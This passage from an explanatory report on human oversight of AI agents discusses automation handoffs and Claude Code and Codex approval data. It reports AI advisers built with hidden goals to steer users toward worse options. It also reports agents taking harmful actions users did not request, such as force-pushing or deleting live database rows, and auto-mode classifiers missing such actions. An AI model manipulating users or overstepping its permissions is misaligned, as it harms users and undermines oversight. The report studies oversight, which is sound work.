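Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded by the agent's arguments or just went along. KIberblick's details suggest some of each. In 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like going along. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, which looks more like persuasion. Either way, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and if the coin had landed the other way, the analyst would have heard an equally confident case for that option.

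No group in the experiment worked with an agent that had no assigned side, and an agent instructed to take a side probably influences people more than most agents do. But ordinary agents also tend to favour particular options. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it made the same five choices, including the recommendation, in 91% of runs. The trial spread the agent's influence evenly over both options by assigning its side with a coin flip, but in ordinary use many organisations could make the same choice because they use the same model. Each might then take the others' agreement as independent support.

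According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent. A sample of 50 would miss modest differences, and the participants knew the methods but not the farming. Still, the contrast with the radiologists makes sense, because an expert can recognise a wrong rating but has no error to detect when both options are defensible.

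Expertise seems to help when a task can have invalid answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the task.

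The AI also had benefits in the farming study. Eleven further recruits chose to work without it, and 凤凰网 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55% of the analyses done without AI (about six of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. These are small numbers, and people who decline an AI tool may differ from those who accept it. But an employer who read them would have good reason to give analysts the agent, which would also bring its preferences into their work.

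Another experiment did include a neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, before and after talking to an AI. One option was better than the rest. Some AI advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) prints instructions for advisers with a hidden goal, telling them they will earn 100 points if the user ends up preferring the promoted option and none if the user prefers the best one.

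The advisers with a hidden goal shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Unlike Claude Code in the farming study, these advisers were designed to mislead, so the shifts are weak evidence of how much ordinary software sways people. But most people still called the advisers helpful, which suggests that asking users whether an adviser was helpful is a poor way to find out whether it steered them.

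### Repeated use, and work without the aid

People who notice that an AI has become unreliable can adjust, at least partly. *Measuring Human Resilience* includes an experiment in which the AI's help got worse partway through a task that involved choosing moves. Performance fell sharply, then partly recovered. This is more encouraging than the decline over a session in Anthropic's study. Feedback may explain the difference, since people who keep getting bad results have a reason to look harder at the next suggestion, while testers who approved a dangerous command saw no harm follow and so didn't learn from the mistake.

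Some of the harm from relying on AI appears only when people have to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading-comprehension experiment in which 85 people had AI help with the earlier problems and 83 did not. Everyone then did the last three problems alone. The group that had used AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more. The same pattern appeared in earlier experiments with mathematics problems.

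A short experiment can't show the loss of skill that might build up over years, and the extra skipping suggests that people were partly less willing to try. But when a reviewer has to take over because the software fails, being less willing to try would have much the same effect as having lost skill.

How people use AI help seems to affect how well they perform without it. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues in which 61% of the people with AI access used it mainly to get direct solutions. Their unaided performance fell below their own earlier score. Another 27% used it for hints and clarification, and they improved. The groups had started out level. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more interested in learning. To settle the question, a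 researcher would have to randomly assign people to a version that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

### Effort, endorsement and inertia

Psychologists and economists studied defaults long before AI agents existed, often in decisions such as pension saving, and found that people tend to keep them. The average across published experiments may overstate the effect, because journals have tended to favour studies that find one. Researchers disagree about how much the average shrinks after correcting for this bias.

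A refund clerk might let a proposed payment stand for at least three reasons. The first is effort, since checking the claim takes four minutes and approving the payment takes a second. The second is implied endorsement, in which the clerk takes the proposal as a sign that the claim has already been reviewed using better information. The third is inertia, in which the clerk leaves things as they are even if a change would take no effort and nobody had recommended the current setting.

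The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is effort, the shop should make checking quicker or ask for fewer checks. If it is endorsement, the shop could hide the proposal until the clerk has formed a view. If it is inertia, the shop should review its rule for what happens when the clerk doesn't respond.

A pre-selected option often involves all three. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which players choose between baskets of prizes and can pay to reveal what the prizes are worth. When the game pre-selected a basket, people took it about 88% of the time. They had to actively accept or reject it, so they couldn't end up with it by doing nothing. But accepting it meant they didn't have to pay to look at the others, and some players may have read the pre-selection as a tip. Whether 88% is too high depends on how good the basket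 was. Other rounds recommended a random basket without pre-selecting it, and comparing the two kinds of round could help show what pre-selection adds to a suggestion.

The best evidence that effort plays a role comes from experiments that change how much people have to think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with an AI that suggested how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants saw its answer with a simple explanation, while others used designs, called cognitive forcing functions, that made them think about the case before they could rely on the AI. When the AI was wrong, the people who had to think did significantly better than those given the simple explanation, so at least part of the problem was that people hadn't stopped to think. But people with no AI did better still on those cases. Forcing people to think therefore removed only some of the harm, apparently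 because the suggestion still influenced them.

The farming study is better at ruling out inertia. Nobody had pre-selected a method, and the agent could write the code for either one. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed, whereas inertia would have kept them where they were. They may have switched because they took the agent's preference as expert advice, because its arguments persuaded them, or because arguing back took effort, and the design can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate the first two by giving some analysts the agent's preference without its reasons. They could also tell some analysts that a coin flip had chosen the agent's side. Analysts who still followed the agent couldn't be treating its preference as expert advice, though its arguments might still persuade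 them.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's tester study could reflect either effort or endorsement. Testers might have tired of reading, or 50 harmless prompts might have taught them to trust the agent, just as ten correct suggestions built the radiologists' trust. A break halfway through the session could help tell these apart, since rest should restore attention but wouldn't give testers any reason to trust the agent less.

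None of these experiments included a rule that carried out the software's proposal if the person didn't answer, so they can't show how much difference the refund shop's ten-minute rule makes by itself. The shop could find out by randomly assigning its clerks to one of two screens, with the same claims, the same proposals and enough time to check each one. The first screen would pay an unanswered proposal after ten minutes, while the second would keep it waiting for an answer. If more wrong refunds went out with the first screen, neither a backlog nor more convincing proposals could explain the difference.

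## Experiments on passing control and information between people and software

Cars that drive themselves part of the time have a built-in rule for what happens when the driver doesn't respond. When the software reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't do so in time, the car stops, drifts out of its lane or hits whatever is ahead, depending on the design and the road. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this handoff, nearly all in driving simulators, where a late response harms nobody.

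### From the first touch to steady steering

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared results from 129 studies, only five of which used a real car. Take-over time ran from the request to take over, or from the event on the road that called for a response, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres.

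Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long drivers wait when they can. Studies that changed one condition at a time better show what delays drivers.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time limit instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
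| Driver holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Car issues a request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The last row is a reason to be careful with the overall average, because volunteers may take over several times in one session, while a driver who has to take over twice a year gets very little practice.

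After taking the controls, drivers still need time before they can steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers in the first minute after the automation switched off on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one version and, in the other, whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then made many, and steered steadily only after 35 to 40 seconds. At the road's speed limit of 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

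Drivers did better when the automation switched off on a schedule than when it switched off because they weren't looking at the road. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second version always made drivers take over while they were looking away. But by the third switch-off in that version, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road so that the automation stayed on.

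Three seconds after a request to take over, most drivers are already braking or steering, so they can act on their own judgement. But many probably don't yet have the information they need to judge the situation. A log that marks the handoff as complete when drivers first touch the controls would therefore overstate how much control many of them have.

Car makers therefore have to decide how much warning to give. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that applies in all situations. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so a limit based on the average leaves the slow ones without enough time. Warning drivers too early can also do harm, because they may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long a driver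 will need in a particular situation and adding a margin.

The same objection applies to allowing a fixed ten minutes for every refund or 60 seconds for every question from a coding agent. A shop has an easier job than a car maker, because it can give a difficult claim an extra hour, while a car maker can't control how far away an obstacle is.

Some cars give drivers almost no warning before they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two vehicles reached situations their steering software couldn't handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Few drivers could do anything useful in that time, so to stay in the lane they would have had to notice the problem before the request.

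### Drivers who take over without a request

On real roads, drivers often brake or steer before the software disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their speed under supervision. They excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, and analysed 6,206 cases. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the software disengaged, though typically by only about a tenth of a second.

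In 2,031 cases, the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the software disengaged. For each one, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, or how long the car would take to reach the other vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the handoff than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the software disengaged.

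These drivers weren't necessarily doing worse than the software would have. Many probably took over because the gap was already shrinking, and braking takes a moment to work. But the most dangerous moment often came just after the driver accepted control, which is a good reason not to judge a handoff by whether the person accepted it.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or was recorded in a way that didn't match the video. The recordings can't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault. Whatever the cause, the driver could see the vehicle and take control without waiting for permission.

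A driver can check the software's information about the road by looking through the windscreen, but a refund clerk usually knows about the parcel only from the record the software used.

### Out of the loop

People who watch a process without running it have to work out what is happening before they can take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then made it fail. Those who had left more of the task to the system took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people part of the decision, seemed to protect them best.

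Later experiments compared higher and lower degrees of automation in many kinds of task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis of 18 such studies. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse, and more automation also went with poorer awareness of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

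The harm seemed most likely once software selected the action as well as analysing information. The refund shop would reach that point when its software started proposing payments instead of only displaying order histories.

Few of the 18 studies involved professionals doing complex, realistic work, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Software helped the crews carry out operating procedures, with more automation in some runs than in others. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and their handling of failures didn't get measurably worse.

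Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted the theory in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which reexamined four simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. They identified 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of events, but after experts examined the episodes, they concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. However, most participants in that study were engineers working alone rather than crews of licensed operators.

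Wickens and colleagues replied to the 2020 paper in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors*. Their main objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant didn't close, but the software guiding the crews kept working, and better guidance could easily help a crew deal with a faulty valve. The lumberjack effect concerns crews whose guidance disappears or becomes wrong.

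They also questioned the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, and the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their scepticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

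The objection about the valve is convincing, and it suggests both sides could be right about different situations. A clerk with good software may cope better than one without it when a courier loses a van full of parcels, but worse when the software itself starts misreading claims. Jamieson and Skraaning still have a point that simple laboratory tasks can't show how large the second effect would be among trained crews.

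The argument about awareness applies to stale handoffs. A clerk who approves a refund using a two-hour-old record may know that delivery status matters, and so score well on a test of which facts are important, but still not know that the parcel has arrived.

### Passing instructions to software

Handoffs from people to software begin with a person deciding how closely to stay involved. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compares designs close to approve-first and veto. Students worked through an emergency procedure with software that either waited for their approval before acting or carried on unless they stepped in, although critical decisions still needed their approval. They rated the time pressure at 28 out of 100 when the software carried on by itself and 19 when it waited.

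Overall workload hardly differed between the designs, but the students responded about a fifth faster to a second task when the software carried on by itself. That design may free some attention while making people feel more hurried. The experiment was about workload and trust, so it doesn't show which design would stop more wrong actions.

People may also hand over more as they get used to a system. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people at a technical university an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, participants chose whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it but check the result, or leave the task entirely to the AI. They chose to check 59% of the time and to delegate fully 12% of the time. Even when they gave the AI the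 highest trust rating, they chose to check in 37 of 64 cases.

The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each further task, after adjusting for how much people trusted the AI. If that rate held steady, the odds would more than triple between the first task and the seventh. However, the plausible range is 2% to 45% per task, and participants only stated their intentions. The result still fits the concern that people can stop checking out of habit, without deciding that checking is unnecessary.

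Software given a long task has to retain its instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent may replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Suppose a supervisor at the refund shop tells an agent in the morning to ask before paying any claim over €200. By the afternoon, after hundreds of claims, the agent's summary of the morning leaves out the limit, and the agent pays a €300 claim without asking. The instruction still applies, but the supervisor doesn't know that the agent no longer has it.

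A seeded test could measure how often this happens. The tester would give an agent the same limit and the same claims in two conversations, one short enough to keep whole and one summarized partway through, and then submit a claim for €300 in each. Agents sometimes ignore instructions they still have, so only the extra failures in the summarized conversation would be due to the summary.

A similar test could cover facts that change after the agent reads them. The agent reads that a parcel is missing, and the tester marks it as delivered before the agent pays. The tester changes nothing in half the runs, to measure how much time the agent spends on needless checks. An agent that reread every record before every step would probably pass, but it might be too slow to be worth using.

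The results of either test would apply to only one combination of model, tools and summarising method, and a software update could change any of these. The shop can protect some instructions more simply, for example by putting the €200 limit in its payment system, where no summary can remove it. That is harder to do with an instruction such as "be careful with customers who have complained before".

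### What hospitals learned about handoffs

Doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and omitting a detail can seriously harm a patient. I-PASS is a structured format for these handoffs. The doctor who is leaving explains how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and describes what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points.

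Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors and preventable harm to patients fell after several children's hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff format. The hospitals also trained their doctors and had senior staff observe handoffs and give feedback. The study compared periods before and after the change, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the format.

Some of these practices should also work with software. Planning for what might go wrong turns a bare instruction into a conditional one, such as "pay this claim unless the parcel turns up first." An expiry date similarly limits a standing instruction, such as the one to pay late-parcel claims during a postal strike. Asking the agent to repeat its instructions takes little effort and would catch some misunderstandings at the start.

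A doctor who repeats a plan correctly at seven o'clock will usually remember it at nine, but an agent can repeat an instruction perfectly and lose it an hour later when software shortens the conversation. The agent would therefore need to repeat its instructions after every summary as well as at the handoff. A doctor also visits the patient and may notice a change that nobody mentioned in the handoff, while an agent can detect only the changes that reach it through the records and tools it uses.

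Doctors can also phone the colleague who has just left. An agent can ask its supervisor a question, but the question may wait in a queue or time out, as happened to the developer whose coding agent went ahead after 60 seconds.

### What laboratory handoffs leave out

Most experiments keep the delay before a handoff short. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car prompted drivers to take over nine times, each time 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. Short delays let researchers collect many takeovers quickly, but they leave little time for a person's attention or knowledge of the situation to fade.

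*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer delays. In a driving simulator, 24 people slept during automated drives of 20, 40 or 60 minutes, then were woken and given 30 seconds to take over. If a driver didn't respond, the car stopped. The length of the nap made little difference to how people drove afterwards, but they made more errors after waking from deeper sleep. Their heart rates rose while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, so they were under stress before they were fully awake.

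Even this experiment tested only some of the effects of a long delay. The drivers woke on a straight, empty road, where they needed to know almost nothing about the previous hour. A supervisor who returns to an agent after an hour may have to find out which files it changed, which approvals it used and whether the reasons for those approvals still apply.

Laboratory experiments also tend to test handoffs one at a time. A session with nine takeovers repeats the same transfer nine times, starting fresh each time. At work, a manager may instruct an agent, which passes part of the job to a second agent, which returns a summary for a clerk to approve. If each transfer kept a given condition in the instructions intact 95% of the time, about 81% of conditions would survive four transfers and 60% would survive ten. The 95% rate is invented, and real losses might be smaller or might be concentrated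 in the most complicated instructions. An experiment on a single handoff can't distinguish between those possibilities.

Remote operation of ships could involve such handoffs. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. One role they describe is an operator ashore who stands by until the ship's software signals for help. That operator may have to take over a situation that the software, and perhaps a colleague, has been handling for some time.

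The biggest omission from these experiments is probably the person who doesn't know that a transfer has happened. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers were told about the system and practised before the main test, which gave them eight seconds to take over. Of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues compared, 486 included a request to take over, and the other 34 included an event on the road that called for a response. Takeover time has to be measured from either the request or the event.

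An agent's summary can drop a supervisor's instruction without the supervisor noticing. To study this, an experimenter could remove an instruction without telling the participant, let the agent keep working, and measure how long the participant takes to notice. The experimenter would also count the participants who never notice.

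## Usage data from companies that run AI agents

Companies that run AI agents have records of users supervising the agents on real projects, where mistakes could damage the users' own files. These records cover far more people than any experiment does. But the users were not randomly assigned to settings, and the companies choose which figures to publish.

### What experienced users do differently

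Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code in the months when the agent still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

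Anthropic leans towards the view that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, though the data could also mean that they gradually give up supervising. New users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can stop the agent at the next approval prompt.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users keep watching the agent. But the automatic approval and interruption rates are both averages over all sessions by users with a given amount of experience. If 40% of those sessions run on automatic approval, many of the interruptions may come from the other 60%. The interruption rate in automatically approved sessions alone would be a much better measure of whether users still watch when they don't have to approve each action. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder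 tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users watch.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or correct something, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

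Switching to automatic approval also means that the agent acts without waiting for permission, and the user can stop an action only before it finishes. That is fine for an edit to a file under version control, which the user can undo, but a deletion may finish before anyone has read the command. Anthropic sampled about a million actions by agents that customers run through its public API and estimated that 0.8% of them, or one in 125, were irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

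An agent is easier to watch when its turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough that a user may well watch it, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in the autumn. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and a user who comes back at the end is reviewing work the agent has already finished.

The API data suggest that people supervise agents less on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

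On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its own stops, it offered users a choice between approaches. These stops let users make decisions they might otherwise have missed, but only the ones the agent asks about.

### From one approval to a standing grant

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users accepted 97% of approval prompts, compared with the 93% reported in March in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

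Users who reject two plans in five are still willing to disagree with the software. A plan comes before the work and describes it in terms users can compare with what they wanted, while a prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command, which is usually harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise more real authority over them. It doesn't show that users rejected the right plans or missed dangerous commands, since a high approval rate proves little by itself. A company that wanted to preserve human control might do well to ask fewer, larger questions.

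Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". This approves the command on the screen and creates a permission that covers later ones, so a decision about one case also settles others that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the exact effect depends on the type of tool.

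Users can also write such permissions themselves, as allow rules. A developer might add a rule that lets the agent run any command beginning with "python" after being asked to approve the same harmless test ten times. But these commands can run any Python script, including one that deletes a folder or sends files to a stranger, so the rule permits almost anything.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules, such as one for Python, that it considers practically equivalent. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with an allow rule. If they cover only those with a rule, the shares of all users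 would be about half as large.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches another Codex agent with its restrictions turned off. These employees presumably understood the risk better than most people, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the habits.

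An allow rule can also stay in force after the reason for it is gone, or apply to people who never agreed to it. Teams can store Claude Code's permission settings with their shared code, which gives every developer on the project the same rules. Suppose one developer allows all Python commands while the project contains only test data. A year later, the project has access to customer records, the developer has left, and a new colleague's agent is running under the old rule, which is now a stale handoff.

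### How automatic review became the default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a research preview for the Team plan that users had to switch on. It became generally available on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the new default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that it took effect on 14 August. Enterprise customers, and those who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. An update on 25 September made auto mode the default on every plan, according to timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginner's guide in Chinese.

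On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In about seven months, auto mode had gone from an option for programmers to the default for a much wider group. Anthropic's current documentation also lists it as the default for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

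OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, in April. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit certain files and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox, and under Auto-review a second agent grants or denies that approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore saw three prompts instead of the 720 they would have seen under manual approval.

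OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate about the agent, whose actions outside the sandbox still need approval. But the swap matters to the user, because another reviewer now gives that approval instead.

In August, a Codex user with automatic review had usually chosen it, or their employer had, while a new Claude Code user could have it without choosing anything. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) explains that in May, Codex sent approval requests to the user unless someone changed the setting. In August, users could turn on Auto-review by adding an option to the command that starts Codex, according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026).

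### Whether the change of default moved authority

Under manual approval, users could stop a command they objected to before it ran. In auto mode, the classifier lets most commands through without a prompt, so users can stop those commands only if they are watching. In that sense, the new default moved authority over individual actions from users to the classifier.

Many users already had little of that authority. Nobody reviewed commands in the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, so switching to auto mode added a check. Auto mode also suspends allow rules that permit almost anything, because commands covered by them would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer with a rule allowing all Python commands therefore gets more review in auto mode than in Claude Code's manual approval mode.

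Careful users who liked the old default had the most to lose. They had no reason to change the setting, so many of them probably had no saved preference for manual approval. The settings file did not distinguish a developer who had read every prompt for a year from one who had never opened the settings page. Anthropic left a default alone if the user had pinned it, and said that people who had set a different one might get a prompt asking whether to switch. Everyone else got a notice and started in auto mode.

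In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It had tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, though that doesn't show how it would do on the original 52 cases.

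In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier might treat that as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user would know at once whether they had meant that, but auto mode no longer prompts them to confirm it.

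Handing work from one agent to another makes consent harder to trace. When Claude delegates part of a job, the second agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's request would normally be. Anything Claude invented can then look like something a person asked for. Anthropic's classifier checks the task when Claude hands it over, while the original request is still visible, and then checks the second agent's actions before the results come back.

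Users still have the formal right to decide who reviews, and can press Shift+Tab to return to manual approval unless their employer has fixed the setting. But they used to have the right to approve each step by default, and must now opt out of auto mode to keep it.

Some people opt out of auto mode for particular jobs. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when a session touches the company's live systems. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, lets agents run overnight but returns to manual review before Claude comments on a colleague's code. Both have delegated deliberately, because they know which decisions they are giving up and take some back. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they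 are probably more attentive than most. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code users, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Claude Code also returns to manual approval, without the user asking, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a screen where it can request approval, it ends the process instead.

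This protects against an agent that keeps trying something the classifier flags as dangerous, but not against dangerous actions the classifier allows by mistake, because those don't count towards either limit. False alarms will also rarely return control to a person. In Anthropic's March test, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. When control does return to a person, they may not have looked at the session for hours.

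### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's best-known evidence that auto mode is safer comes from 1,053 testers who missed most planted commands, but the company also published a comparison from real use. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A seven on the ten-point severity scale meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

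Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that scored at least seven for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The manual rate was also higher at every other severity level that Anthropic tested. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that auto mode cut serious unintended harm by more than half.

But auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users chose their own mode. People like Kunsman switch to manual review when a session involves live systems, where an error can do the most damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of review were equally good. The bias could also favor manual review, since people may use auto mode for longer jobs, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

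"Manual approval" doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful action. About half of command-line users had allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from permissions granted earlier rather than careless approvals.

Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. This could reverse the result, as an invented example with the same two percentages shows.

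| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but causes slightly more serious harm overall. That could happen if its sessions were longer and so gave the safety systems more to flag. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share that its systems flagged. Its figures also exclude harm in unflagged sessions.

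The grading adds some uncertainty because a model had to judge whether each user had explicitly asked for the harmful action, and auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on a similar judgement. If the grader made similar mistakes, it could have accepted vague requests as permission and excluded some of the harm that the classifier had let through.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. It is better evidence that manual approval often fails to prevent harm, because serious unintended harm occurred in sessions with manual approval.

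Anthropic could have learned more from the change of default by moving a random half of its users to auto mode a month before the rest and comparing harm across all sessions in the two groups. Anyone who switched back would still have counted as part of their original group, so that users' choices couldn't distort the result.

### Who does the work in AI research

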